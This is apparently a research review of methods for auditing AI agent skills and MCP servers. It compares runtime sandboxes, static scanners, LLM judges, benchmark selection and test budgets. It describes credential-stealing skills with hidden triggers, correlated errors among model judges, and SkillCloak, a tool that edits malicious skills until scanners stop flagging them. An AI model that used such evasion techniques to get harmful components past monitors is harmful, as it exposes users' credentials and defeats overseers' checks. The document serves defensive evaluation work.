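Removing the tracking raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%, or from 3 to 24 of 150 tests. Those tests appear to be 50 harmless skills in three versions each, so the effective sample is smaller than 150. Detection of malicious skills fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%. In this benchmark, tracking mainly helped to clear harmless skills that use both sensitive files and the network.

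Tracking and control runs provide different evidence. If the organiser compresses auth.json before sending it, a control run can show that the upload happens only with the skill, but not what the upload contained. Tracking can connect the upload to auth.json. But if the agent itself decides to back up the whole folder online, the marked data is uploaded too, and an auditor relying on tracking alone would blame the skill. Using both methods covers these cases but requires extra runs.

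Neither method decides whether a transfer was legitimate. SkillDetonate relies on a list of trusted addresses, so a harmless client that sends its own token to its own service can trigger an alarm if the auditor hasn't listed that service. A monitor of files and network traffic may also miss harm that comes from what an agent later recommends, such as the attacker-controlled software packages that Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study in *Trust Me, Import This*.

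### How far to trust a model's verdict

Both SkillSentry and RSA use language models to interpret traces. SkillSentry scored much higher when the same model generated the tests and judged the results (93.57% on average) than when two different models did (73.89%). The model that generated the tests was also the best judge in 10 of 12 comparisons. These averages combine F1 scores on two benchmarks with recall on a third, HarmfulSkillBench, which contains only harmful skills, so a judge that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

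Li and colleagues mainly credit consistency, since a second model that reads the contract more broadly may dismiss a transfer that the first model wrote its test to catch. The alternative explanation is shared error, in which a model approves its own mistaken reasoning. However, the scores measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels rather than between the two roles, so shared mistakes would normally lower the scores unless the labels contain the same mistakes.

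The result therefore favours consistency as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out shared errors in the matched pairs. A model that wrongly treats the organiser's transfer as part of tidying may never write a test for it, and would probably excuse the transfer if it appeared in another test. Li and colleagues could test the two explanations separately by giving every judge the same traces and the same written contract. If mixed pairs then did as well as matched ones, differing contracts would explain the gap.

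Research on model judges in other settings gives good reason to worry that a judge will share the errors of the model it assesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour outputs from their own model family. Part of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error on hard questions, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures only how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from a comparable model. An audit could use the same baseline by checking whether a judge excuses failures in tests it wrote more often than in equally poor tests from another model.

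A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. If both clear a skill, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

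Auditors can also rely less on the model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues' scanner, SCS, uses a model to translate a skill's instructions into a simple program, then applies fixed rules to look for harmful data flows. Its accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 88.9% across five models. MalSkills, which relies more on a model's judgement, ranged from 58.5% to 77.4% on the same skills. Results can also be stable without fixed rules. The accuracy of MASB, another model-based scanner, varied by only three points, though it never exceeded 61%.

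Those scanners read files without running them, but the same split between program and model would suit runtime evidence. A program can check whether a file disappeared or a marked value left the sandbox, and the model can judge whether the advertised task needed it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pairing of judge and judged model against known answers. For an audit, the calibration cases should include harmless skills that legitimately read credentials and contact outside services, because attacks and trivial skills alone don't test whether the judge can tell such skills from attacks.

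## How much targeting has been shown to add

Researchers could measure what targeting adds by comparing a fixed task suite with tests built for each component, using the same components, agent, monitors and number of runs. None of the systems described so far has been tested this way. Their developers compared them with static scanners or cut-down versions of the same systems, so each comparison changes something besides the test conditions.

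The experiment would also need more skills than several of these evaluations used. Researchers would need about 120 harmful skills for each method, or fewer if both methods test the same skills, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 85% recall from 70%. RSA's evaluation had 50 harmful skills, and some of SkillSentry's comparisons seem to have had 25.

### RSA and the static scanners

Lan and Xiao tested RSA on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills. They based the malicious skills on two existing collections of attacks, CIK-Bench and Skill-Inject. They took the benign ones from OpenClaw's public ecosystem and checked them by hand and against labels from earlier research. RSA flagged 44 of the malicious skills and 4 of the benign ones.

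| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |
| SkillScanner, default | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| Semgrep, custom rules | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Semgrep, generic rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |

The 77% accuracy given for the best static scanner doesn't quite match the other figures in its row. A recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 12%, each measured on 50 skills, would give an accuracy of 79%, so RSA's lead is either 13 or 11 points.

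All six alternatives to RSA read a skill's files without running them. None was a generic task suite, so the results can't show whether RSA's tasks did better than a fixed set would have. RSA has a language model read each skill, then runs the skill on tasks chosen to suit it, and any part of this process could explain why it caught nine more malicious skills than the default SkillScanner. The 44 detections also include any skill whose harmful code the agent read and refused to run, so 44 isn't a count of observed harm.

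RSA detected 44 of 50 skills, so the 95% interval for its recall is about 76% to 94%. The interval for its false-positive rate is about 3% to 19%.

The choice of benign skills may have made the false-positive rate lower than it would be in a registry. Lan and Xiao classify 31 of the malicious skills under networks, payments or email, but none of the benign ones. More than half of the benign skills are general assistants or tools for the agent's memory, categories that contain no malicious skills. Some of the general assistants may well use a network, but the test set seems to contain few harmless email clients or payment tools, which are the kind of skill most likely to set off a false alarm.

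Lan and Xiao also ran RSA without its stored knowledge of attacks and past mistakes. Recall fell from 88% to 82%, a difference of three malicious skills, and the false-positive rate rose from 8% to 16%, a difference of four benign ones. Even if no skill moved the other way, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and four an eighth of the time. Part of the stored knowledge came from a first run on ten skills, so if any of those ten were also in the test set, the full version of RSA had an unfair advantage on them.

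The comparison provides little evidence about what targeting adds, because RSA profiled each skill and wrote tasks for it in both versions. It measures whether experience improves tests that are already targeted.

RSA's detection also held up when Lan and Xiao rewrote malicious skills to look harmless.

### Taking the guidance out of SkillSentry

Li and colleagues come closest to testing targeting directly. They removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time, and one version ran skills on tasks that were not based on any analysis of the package. The table gives the recall of the versions relevant to targeting.

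| Version | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.50% | 96.12% | 94.74% |
| Runs without source guidance | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Source analysis without runs | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| No decoys | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| No check that the package supports each test plan | 52% | 48% | 64% |
| No review of legitimate use | 86% | 76% | 88% |

SkillSentry found almost nothing without source guidance. Li and colleagues explain that unguided tasks rarely satisfy hidden triggers, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on generic suites.

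The sample behind this result appears to be small. Every percentage below the top row corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 50 on HarmfulSkillBench and out of 25 on the other two benchmarks. If those were the sample sizes, the unguided runs caught 1 of 50, 2 of 25 and 1 of 25, or 4 of 100 harmful skills in total. The full method's figures must come from larger sets, since 99.50% is impossible with 50 skills but fits 199 of 200. Li and colleagues say they used a sample only to measure cost, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

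If the full method and the reduced versions were tested on different skills, the top row is the wrong baseline. The results without the review of legitimate use help estimate a better one. That review can only withdraw findings, so removing it shouldn't lower recall. Without it, SkillSentry caught about 84% of harmful skills across the three benchmarks. The full method should therefore have caught at most about 84% of the same skills, allowing for some variation between runs.

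With 84 as the baseline, the evidence for source guidance remains strong, because the drop from 84 to 4 is far too large to be explained by sampling. The evidence for decoys becomes much weaker. SkillSentry caught 80 of the 100 skills without them, so they may have added only four. The same doubt applies to the drop in F1 score from 96% to 85% that Li and colleagues report when decoys are removed.

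SkillSentry's source analysis alone, without running the skills, also caught 80 of the 100 harmful skills, with the same recall on each benchmark as the version without decoys. Running source-guided tests in an ordinary environment therefore caught no more harmful skills than reading the package did. It also wrongly flagged five of the 50 harmless skills, compared with four for reading alone. Reading and running may have caught different skills, but the totals don't show whether they did.

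Without its check on test plans, SkillSentry caught only 54 of 100 harmful skills. This is surprising, because removing a filter would normally increase the number of findings. Unsupported plans may have used up the available runs, leaving none for the good ones. If so, an auditor who targets the wrong behaviour loses many detections as well as time.

The unguided version differs from a generic task suite, and an adversarial suite with planted credentials might catch more than 4 in 100. Without source analysis, SkillSentry may also have observed some harmful effects but failed to confirm them because it had no package content to explain them.

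SkillSentry's full results also depend heavily on the benchmark. On MalSkillBench, the scanner Skill Vetter caught 98.73% of harmful skills when it ran in OpenClaw, while SkillSentry caught 94.74%. Skill Vetter's false-positive rate was slightly higher, at 3.88% compared with 2.33%. On SkillTrustBench the two had similar recall, but Skill Vetter flagged 49.48% of the harmless skills and SkillSentry flagged 4.15%. The largest difference in recall was on HarmfulSkillBench, where Skill Vetter caught 89% and SkillSentry caught 99.50%.

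Li and colleagues also ran a test on skills that were harmless until other researchers inserted a harmful capability. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector had the highest average F1 score when it used a language model, at 89.63% compared with 86.32% for SkillSentry. But it flagged 29.47% of harmless skills, while SkillSentry flagged 3.94%. In most of these comparisons, SkillSentry's runs helped more by reducing false alarms than by detecting more harmful skills.

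### The same instruction for every skill

Truong-Le and colleagues gave their sandbox agent the same instruction for every skill, which was to use the skill safely and try its set-up checks, examples, dry runs and tests with dummy inputs. A set of language models then judged each skill from its contents, with or without further evidence. The test set contained 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Evidence given to the judging models | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
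|---|---|---|
| Skill contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static scan | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 |
| Contents, static scan and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 |

Adding runtime evidence to the skill's contents raised recall from 0.68 to 0.79 and cut the false-positive rate by 27 points. The evidence for the drop in false positives is stronger. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, the 95% interval is about 13 to 41 points for that drop and about −2 to 25 points for the gain in recall. Since both versions were run on the same skills, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

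The instruction that did well here had the same wording for every skill, but it led to different tasks because the agent had to read each skill's SKILL.md to find out which workflows to try. A PDF skill would get a dummy PDF, and an email skill might get a mock message. In this way it resembles the instruction described earlier to use every documented function. It did not tell the agent to plant a particular file that the skill might steal.

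The test also doesn't isolate runtime evidence, because the judging models always had the skill's contents and Truong-Le and colleagues had no version that used runtime evidence alone. Some of the "runtime" evidence itself came from reading the skill, since the sandbox agent recorded unsafe instructions instead of following them. That agent was Claude Opus 4.8, while the models that examined the contents for the verdict were smaller Qwen models. The nine extra detections may therefore be due as much to a more capable model reading the skill closely as to anything the skill did.

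The development process may also have helped. Truong-Le and colleagues used 560 other skills from the same sources as the test set to develop the patterns that score runtime evidence. They made sure no exact copy appeared in both sets, but close variants of an attack could have appeared in both. They also ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so another run might have produced different evidence.

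More evidence didn't always help the judging models. When they received the static scan without runtime evidence, they became much more cautious and missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills. When they already had runtime evidence, adding the same scan helped them catch five more malicious skills without more false alarms. An auditor who adds a new source of evidence should therefore test it together with the sources already in use.

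Ji and colleagues' SkillDetonate gives another reason to doubt that every skill needs its own environment. It uses the same list of sensitive files for every skill, so a skill that looks for an SSH key finds one without the auditor having to profile the skill or predict what it will steal.

SkillDetonate detected 98% of 150 malicious skills from SkillJect, a benchmark of skills carrying injected attacks, and averaged 96.7% across those skills and two disguised versions of each. When Ji and colleagues simply asked the same model, in the same coding harness, whether each skill was malicious, it caught 55.3%. The model flagged none of the harmless originals this way, while SkillDetonate flagged 2%. With the agent held constant, executing and monitoring the skills raised recall by more than 40 points, and none of that gain came from tailoring the environment to a skill.

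The gain was much smaller on real malicious skills. SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of them on average and 87.6% in their original form, while the agent that was only asked for an opinion caught 84.1% of the originals. Cisco's static Skill Scanner caught 98.6% of the originals. Most of these skills belong to a few families with conspicuous instructions, so a scanner can detect them with little more than the right patterns. High recall can mislead without a false-positive rate, which Ji and colleagues did not measure on real skills. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones.

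A broad environment that returns whatever a skill requests may therefore work nearly as well as a hand-built one for attacks on well-known credential files. It would help less with the file organiser, which finds its files by listing a folder instead of opening a known path.

### MCP servers that never start

Evaluations of skills usually begin with packages that the sandbox can load. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much starting there can hide for MCP servers. They built a scanner called SandScope and collected 100 popular GitHub repositories, ranked by stars, and could identify something to run in 91 of them. A shallow scan tried to start each server, complete the protocol's opening exchange, fetch the list of tools and call some of them.

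Thirty-five of the 91 repositories completed this scan. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or complete the opening exchange, and 6 failed or timed out during a tool call. Twenty-eight of the 42 dedicated MCP servers completed the scan, compared with 7 of the 49 repositories that contained MCP code alongside examples or libraries.

Neither targeted nor generic tests work on a server that doesn't start. An auditor who reported results only for the 35 servers that ran would leave out more than 60% of the repositories, and these may differ from the rest. Servers that need credentials or an unusual set-up are more likely both to fail to start and to handle valuable data or access.

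Targeting can still improve testing after a server starts. Tan and colleagues retested the 35 repositories with tests built from each tool's definition, a method they call schema-guided exploration. SandScope planted a unique value in an environment variable and another in a file. It then selected tools that seemed likely to reveal something and filled in their arguments according to the definitions. It put a third unique value in text fields and the planted file's path in file path fields. If any of these values appeared in text that an agent's model would see, SandScope recorded a "witness".

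The second pass ran successfully on 33 repositories and found 60 witnesses in 12 of them. A witness is not necessarily a vulnerability. In one repository, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a value planted there, so in normal use it could expose a real secret. In another, a tool repeated a made-up repository name in an error message, which also counts as a witness even though the caller had supplied the name.

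Tan and colleagues say the second pass found evidence that the shallow scan missed, and their examples make that plausible. But they don't report how many witnesses the shallow scan found, so we can't use the 60 witnesses they do report to measure how much the guided arguments added.

The data on network use give a better idea of what even a guided test leaves untested. In 19 of the 33 repositories, the tools' definitions suggested that they could contact outside services, but the runs showed signs of network activity in only 5 of those 19. The runs also showed signs of network activity in 4 repositories whose definitions had suggested no such ability, including a desktop tool that tried to reach an outside host for browser support. An auditor who used the definitions to choose which servers to monitor for network traffic would have missed the activity in all four.

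Some of the gap arises because SandScope avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing, installing or running things, since a test call could do real damage. These are also the tools that can do the most harm. SandScope also doesn't simulate a full conversation, so it can't find a leak that depends on what the agent does after several calls.

Tan and colleagues could profile far more servers than they could run. They used tool lists and source code to recover the definitions of 1,127 tools in 71 repositories, and 886 of the tools had at least one security-sensitive ability. For about half of the repositories, an auditor could have written a targeted test plan but would have had no working server to try it on.

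In a smaller test on 30 programs with known answers, SandScope detected the planted behaviour in 16 of 18 programs and raised no false alarms on the other 12. It missed two programs designed to contact an attacker's server, because neither program's output contained the evidence SandScope checks for.

### How the benchmarks choose their skills

A benchmark can make runtime tests look better than they are if it admits only skills that have already misbehaved in a sandbox. The largest part of *MalSkillBench* has this problem. The developers generated 3,757 candidate malicious skills and ran each one in a container with a request that matched its advertised purpose. They kept a candidate if at least one of its intended behaviours appeared within 360 seconds. A rejected candidate could be rewritten up to three times. In the end, 3,214 passed, so about one in seven was left out.

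This check improves the labels because a generated skill that never does anything harmful may be broken, and counting it as malicious would penalise a detector for correctly passing it. Two reviewers examined 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with the benchmark's verdict on all of them.

The same check removes working attacks whose triggers the request didn't supply. A skill that leaks files only in the second session would probably fail, as would one that waits for an unusual file. The benchmark can't separate these from broken attacks, so we don't know how many it lost. Candidates that put malicious code in a script or code block passed 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those that relied on written instructions to the agent. A high detection rate on the accepted skills therefore mostly measures how well a test catches attacks that an ordinary request can set off, where targeted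 tests have the least to add.

*MalSkillBench* chose its 703 real skills differently. Two researchers confirmed them by reading their code and instructions. But the collection began with public reports of malicious skills and then added other skills from the same accounts, so it favours attacks that somebody had already noticed. Both methods are likely to miss a well-hidden conditional behaviour.

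Ji and colleagues narrowed the real skills further for SkillDetonate, keeping only those whose effect was complete within the package, ran on Linux and was visible to their monitors. SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of the remaining originals, or 77.5% if the 81 excluded skills are counted as misses. The higher figure measures how well it recognises behaviour that its sandbox can support.

Selection also affects the evidence that seems most favourable to targeting. SkillSentry caught only about 1 of 25 harmful skills from MalSkillBench when its tasks had no source guidance. More than 80% of the malicious skills in that benchmark were generated and had already shown their behaviour in response to a plausible request. If Li and colleagues drew their 25 at random, about 20 should have been of this kind, and missing triggers can't easily explain why SkillSentry caught so few.

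Other explanations are possible. The benchmark's check was designed to look for a known behaviour and, for attacks based on written instructions, counted a refusal by the agent as a pass, whereas SkillSentry required a completed effect and support from the package. SkillSentry's unguided tasks may also have matched the skills' purposes less well than the benchmark's requests did, or the 25 skills may have come mainly from the real ones, many of which depend on downloads that no longer exist. Li and colleagues could settle much of this by running the benchmark's original requests through SkillSentry's monitors. If those requests alone caught most of the 25 skills, an auditor could get much of the apparent benefit of targeting just by asking the agent to do what each skill advertises.

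## Dividing the test budget

If ordinary requests already expose many harmful skills, an auditor must decide how much of a limited budget to give to targeted tests. Software testers have argued since the 1970s about a similar choice between random testing, which draws inputs at random from everything a program accepts, and partition testing, which sorts the inputs into groups and tests each group. In an audit, test conditions take the place of inputs, and a failure is a run in which the component does harm.

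### Random tests and grouped tests

Suppose a skill has 100 possible test conditions, always does harm in 8 of them, and never does in the other 92. The auditor can afford two runs. (These numbers are invented.) If the auditor draws both conditions at random, possibly the same one twice, the chance of seeing harm is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%. If the auditor splits the conditions into two groups and draws one from each, the chance depends on the split:

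| Split | Chance of seeing harm |
|---|---|
| The 8 harmful conditions; the 92 harmless ones | 100% |
| 20 conditions, 6 of them harmful; 80 conditions, 2 of them harmful | 31.8% |
| 50 conditions, 8 of them harmful; 50 harmless ones | 16.0% |
| 50 conditions, 4 of them harmful; 50 conditions, 4 of them harmful | 15.4% |
| 1 harmless condition; 99 conditions, 8 of them harmful | 8.1% |

Each figure is 1 minus the chance that both tests miss. For the second row, that is 1 − (14/20 × 78/80).

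The auditor would already have to know where the harm is to make the best split. The worst split wastes half the budget on a single harmless condition. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out when partition testing works well. It is most useful when some groups of inputs concentrate the failures, but a poor choice of groups can make it several times weaker than random testing.

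Splitting the conditions into two equal groups did no worse than drawing at random, wherever the harmful conditions were. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, explain that this holds whenever each group gets tests in proportion to its size, and that no other allocation guarantees it. With proportional allocation, the average chance that a test misses is the weighted geometric mean of the proportion of harmless conditions in each group. With random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same proportions, which by a standard inequality is never smaller. Any other allocation gives some group less than its share of tests, and random testing does better if the harmful conditions are in that group.

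A small number of tests often can't be divided in exact proportion to group size. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a simple procedure that gives every group one test, then gives each further test to the group with the fewest tests relative to its size. With ten tests and groups of 50, 30 and 20 conditions, the groups get five, three and two. The auditor can stop early or continue without redoing the plan.

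The guarantee is only that grouping does no harm, and the gain may be small. In an experiment reported by Chen and colleagues, researchers deliberately added errors to published programs and compared random testing with running one test from each of many equal-sized groups. Grouping improved detection by about 7.5% on average. The gain reached 27% for some programs and was statistically insignificant for others. The researchers formed the groups without using any knowledge of the errors, so the experiment is better evidence about spreading a generic suite evenly than about targeting.

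### Where grouping pays

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos published a simulation in which partition testing barely beat random testing, which surprised many testers. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) suspected that the result depended on the parameter values chosen, so they varied how many input groups contained failures, how concentrated the failures were and how many tests each group received. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one of the 1984 cases, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be the better choice if sorting the inputs took more effort than running seven extra tests.

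Hamlet and Taylor then made failures more common in groups that random tests seldom reached, as with a hidden trigger. Random testing became as little as 77% as effective as partition testing. They also simulated 24 such groups, each with a small chance of failing on every input. Partition testing was clearly better when that chance was at least 1 in 100, but random testing was better at 1 in 1,000. They conclude that partition testing is better only when it samples more heavily where failures are likely.

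A suspicion can therefore justify an audit test even if it is probably wrong, but testing a long list of far-fetched suspicions can do worse than testing random conditions. Hamlet and Taylor also make an exception for catastrophic failures that are too rare to appear before release. They regard tests designed to provoke such failures as the only way to find them in time.

Nair, James and colleagues (1998) dispute the pessimistic reading of these simulations. In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, they argue that partition testing is useful and that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong. The disagreement matters less for audits than it might seem, because the simulations mostly compare groupings that carry little information about where the failures are, and the file organiser's .json rule is much more informative.

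The same reasoning helps an auditor divide runs within one component. Suppose the auditor has three suspicions about a skill's trigger, with a 50%, 20% and 10% chance of being right, and at most one of them is right. Under the right condition, 60% of runs show the harm. The auditor can afford six runs:

| Runs on each suspicion | Chance of seeing harm |
|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 49.8% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 67.2% |
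| 3, 2, 1 | 69.6% |

The last row comes from giving each run to the suspicion with the largest value of h × 0.4ⁿ, where h is its chance of being right and n is the number of runs it has already had. The most likely suspicion gets the most runs, but after one run that finds nothing, it is no more promising than the second most likely. There is also a 20% chance that all three suspicions are wrong, so an auditor with runs to spare should use some on conditions unrelated to them.

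### When cheap tests beat better ones

These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but a targeted test takes longer because a person or program has to read the component first. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul ask how much longer a targeted test can take before random testing becomes the better use of time.

Böhme and Paul imagine an ideal systematic tester that can sort inputs into groups where either every input fails or none does. It tests each group only once, and each test takes c times as long as a random test. They measure progress by the share of all inputs that belong to a group already tested.

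Their example has 100 equal groups and sets c to 2. In the time it takes to run 80 random tests, the ideal tester covers 40% of the inputs and random testing covers 55%. The two are level at about 80% coverage, after 160 random tests. From then on, the ideal tester is ahead, because random tests increasingly land in groups they have already covered.

For a coverage goal x of at least about 63%, Böhme and Paul prove that random testing reaches the goal sooner on average if c exceeds roughly

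1 / (e × x × (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. The limit is 4.1 for 90% coverage, no more than 38 for 99%, and about 4,000 for 99.99%. It applies across all programs, and for a particular program random testing may win at a much lower c. With equal groups and a 99% goal, for example, the limit is only 4.65. Real targeted tests also fall short of the ideal, which lowers the limit further.

The choice of goal matters a great deal for an audit. In the earlier example, the file organiser's trigger was present in 1 in 1,000 test conditions, so an audit could cover 99% of conditions and still miss it. A run under the right condition was 1,000 times as likely to reveal the leak as a run under random conditions, so it would find this leak more cheaply on average if it cost less than 1,000 times as much. If a skill leaks credentials whenever anyone uses it, an ordinary request reveals the leak just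 as well, and the money spent on profiling is wasted.

The auditor can't know beforehand which kind of skill they are testing, and profiling uses part of the test budget even if the skill turns out to be harmless. Böhme and Paul's model also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, so the limits they derive from it are only a rough guide for tests that depend on an agent.

### Published costs per skill

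Li and colleagues measured the cost of SkillSentry and several scanners on 200 skills from SkillTrustBench. Dividing their token totals by 200 gives the cost per skill:

| Method | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static scan | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill Vetter, run in the agent Hermes | 19 | 3,400 | 850 |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 48 | 15,700 | 3,400 |
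| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 51 | 9,150 | 2,650 |
| SkillSentry | 119 | 188,000 | 7,050 |

SkillSentry takes a little over twice as long as Cisco's model-based scan but uses about 20 times as many input tokens. Its models have to read the skill, the generated test context and the traces, and each test produces four runs.

SkillSentry's time and token use also depend on the skills being tested. It averaged 52 seconds and 51,000 input tokens on HarmfulSkillBench, and 78 seconds and 94,000 input tokens on MalSkillBench. A marketplace budget based on SkillTrustBench could therefore be more than twice as high as necessary.

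SkillDetonate, which runs each skill in one monitored session, takes 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. It takes more time than SkillSentry but uses less than a tenth of the tokens, so which is easier to run depends on whether the auditor is short of machines or of money for model calls. Ji and colleagues consider their system's time and token use acceptable for a check run once per skill, before installation. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different skills, models and equipment.

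### Screening 40,000 skills

Ji and colleagues describe a marketplace that listed over 40,000 skills within months of the skill format becoming an open standard in late 2025. Nearly all of them came from the public, and very few had been vetted. Suppose an auditor wants to test 40,000 skills, and assume that 1% of them, or 400, are harmful.

Based on the SkillTrustBench figures, SkillSentry would need about 1,330 machine-hours to test every skill. It would find 384 of the 400 harmful skills and wrongly flag about 1,640 of the 39,600 clean ones. It would use 7.5 billion input tokens, which would cost $7,500 at an assumed $1 per million, or about $20 for each harmful skill found.

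Fewer than one in five of the flagged skills would be harmful, although 96% of the skills SkillSentry flagged on the benchmark were. About half the skills in SkillTrustBench are harmful, so the benchmark contains far fewer clean skills for each harmful one. The table shows how the result changes if we replace the assumed 1% with the rates that earlier studies reported:

| Share of skills that are harmful | Harmful skills found | Clean skills flagged | Share of flagged skills that are harmful |
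|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 62 of 64 | 1,657 | 4% |
| 1% (assumed) | 384 of 400 | 1,643 | 19% |
| 5.4% (Pandey and colleagues) | 2,076 of 2,160 | 1,570 | 57% |
| 20% (Cisco's figure for ClawHub) | 7,690 of 8,000 | 1,328 | 85% |

Someone then has to review the flagged skills. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every skill (a made-up but plausible figure), the 2,028 flagged skills in the 1% case take about 2,030 working hours. That is more than the machine time, and people's time usually costs much more per hour. A lower false-positive rate may therefore save more money than a faster test.

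An obvious way to save machine time is to scan every skill with something cheaper and run SkillSentry only on those the scan flags. Whether this saves much depends on the filter. It saves time only if

filter time per skill < share of skills it removes × SkillSentry's time per skill.

Cisco's model-based scan barely passes this test. It flags 97% of harmful skills but also 54% of clean ones, so it removes only about 46% of the skills. This saves an average of 55 seconds of SkillSentry's time per skill, but the scan takes 51 seconds. The next table compares it with two other filters, assuming that each filter's errors are independent of SkillSentry's.

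| Filter before SkillSentry | Machine-hours | Time saved | Input tokens | Harmful skills found, of 400 | Clean skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,327 | – | 7.5 billion | 384 | 1,643 |
| Cisco with a language model | 1,280 | 4% | 4.4 billion | 373 | 882 |
| Skill Vetter in Hermes | 790 | 40% | 3.4 billion | 373 | 704 |
| SkillSpector, static scan | 410 | 69% | 2.2 billion | 316 | 466 |

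Cisco's scan saves almost no time but cuts input tokens by 41%. Skill Vetter looks like a better compromise, since it finds about as many harmful skills and saves much more time and many more input tokens. SkillSpector's static scan uses the least time and the fewest tokens, but the combined audit misses 68 harmful skills that SkillSentry would have found on its own.

The independence assumption barely affects the number of harmful skills found, which would be between 313 and 328 with SkillSpector as the filter, however the two systems' misses overlap. The number of clean skills flagged is much less certain. If both systems wrongly flag the same harmless but powerful skills, all 1,643 false alarms could remain. Some overlap in false alarms seems likely, because both systems have to judge skills that read files or use the network for legitimate reasons.

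The time saved also depends on what share of the marketplace's clean skills the filter flags. Cisco's model-based scan flagged only 7.76% of the clean skills in another of Li and colleagues' test sets. At that rate, the scan would save about half of SkillSentry's time instead of 4%. An auditor could measure the rate on a few hundred marketplace skills before choosing a filter.

### How a filter limits what an audit can find

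An audit can't find a harmful skill that its filter has cleared. If the filter flags a share r of the harmful skills, the audit finds at most that share, however good the later tests are.

The limit becomes severe when attackers disguise their skills. Li and colleagues tested the scanners on harmful skills disguised with a technique similar to VulMask, which changes how harmful code looks without changing what it does. SkillSentry caught 76% of them, and Cisco's model-based scan caught 28%. If all 400 harmful skills in the marketplace had this disguise, SkillSentry alone would find 304. With Cisco's scan as a filter, the audit could find at most 112, and would find about 85 if the two systems' misses were independent.

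The 28% is probably 14 of 50 skills, so the true figure could plausibly be from 17% to 42%. The scan also flagged 28% of the clean skills in the same set, so it did no better there than choosing skills at random.

Other filters miss harmful skills that are disguised in other ways. SkillSpector's static scan flagged every harmful skill in the VulMask-like set, along with 80% of the clean ones. But it caught none of the harmful skills in the POISE set or in the set that hid their contents by packing them.

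Attackers can look for these weaknesses because many scanners are public. Ji and colleagues built a tool called SkillCloak that scans a malicious skill, edits whatever caused an alarm and scans again. It keeps an edit only if the number of alarms falls and the attack's essential parts remain. SkillCloak can also pack the whole skill somewhere the scanner doesn't read. Over 90% of the packed skills got past each of the eight scanners that Ji and colleagues tested.

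On real malicious skills, SkillCloak's edits reduced the detection rate of Cisco's static scanner from 98.6% to 10.1%. SkillDetonate still caught 83.8% of the edited skills, but if an auditor used Cisco's scanner to decide which skills to run, at most 10.1% of them would reach SkillDetonate. A filter chosen for its high recall on known malicious skills can therefore exclude most of the edited ones from further testing.

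A filter does less damage if it only decides the order in which the auditor tests skills, with flagged skills first and the rest as time allows. This doesn't reduce the total work if the auditor eventually tests everything, but the auditor finds most undisguised attacks sooner and doesn't assume that unflagged skills are safe.

### A baseline, a risk ranking and a random sample

A registry that doesn't have the budget for a full targeted test of every skill could instead run each skill briefly on generic tasks, mainly to catch harm that appears in ordinary use.

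Generic runs can also take a long time, because the agent still has to do the task. If each run took one minute, the limit that Liu and colleagues used, testing 40,000 skills would take about 667 hours. In that time SkillSentry could test about half the skills and would find about 193 of the 400 harmful ones, even if the registry chose which skills to test at random. Generic runs would have to catch at least 48% of the harmful skills to do as well.

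The evidence is mixed on whether short generic tests would catch harmful skills. SkillSentry's unguided version caught about 4% of harmful skills, but SkillDetonate caught over 87% of real malicious skills while using the same list of sensitive files for every skill. SkillDetonate's runs averaged two and a half minutes, so its result may not hold for one-minute runs. A registry could settle the question for its own skills by running both generic and targeted tests on a few hundred of them.

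The registry could do better than testing a random half of the skills if it tested those with the most dangerous access first. In the data from Pandey and colleagues described earlier, the two highest levels of exposure contained about 26% of the listings but roughly 92% of those judged malicious or suspicious. If the 400 harmful skills were distributed the same way, SkillSentry could test the top 26% in about 340 hours and find around 355 of them. Filtering with SkillSpector's static scan would take longer and find fewer harmful skills, though this comparison leaves out the work of scoring each skill's exposure.

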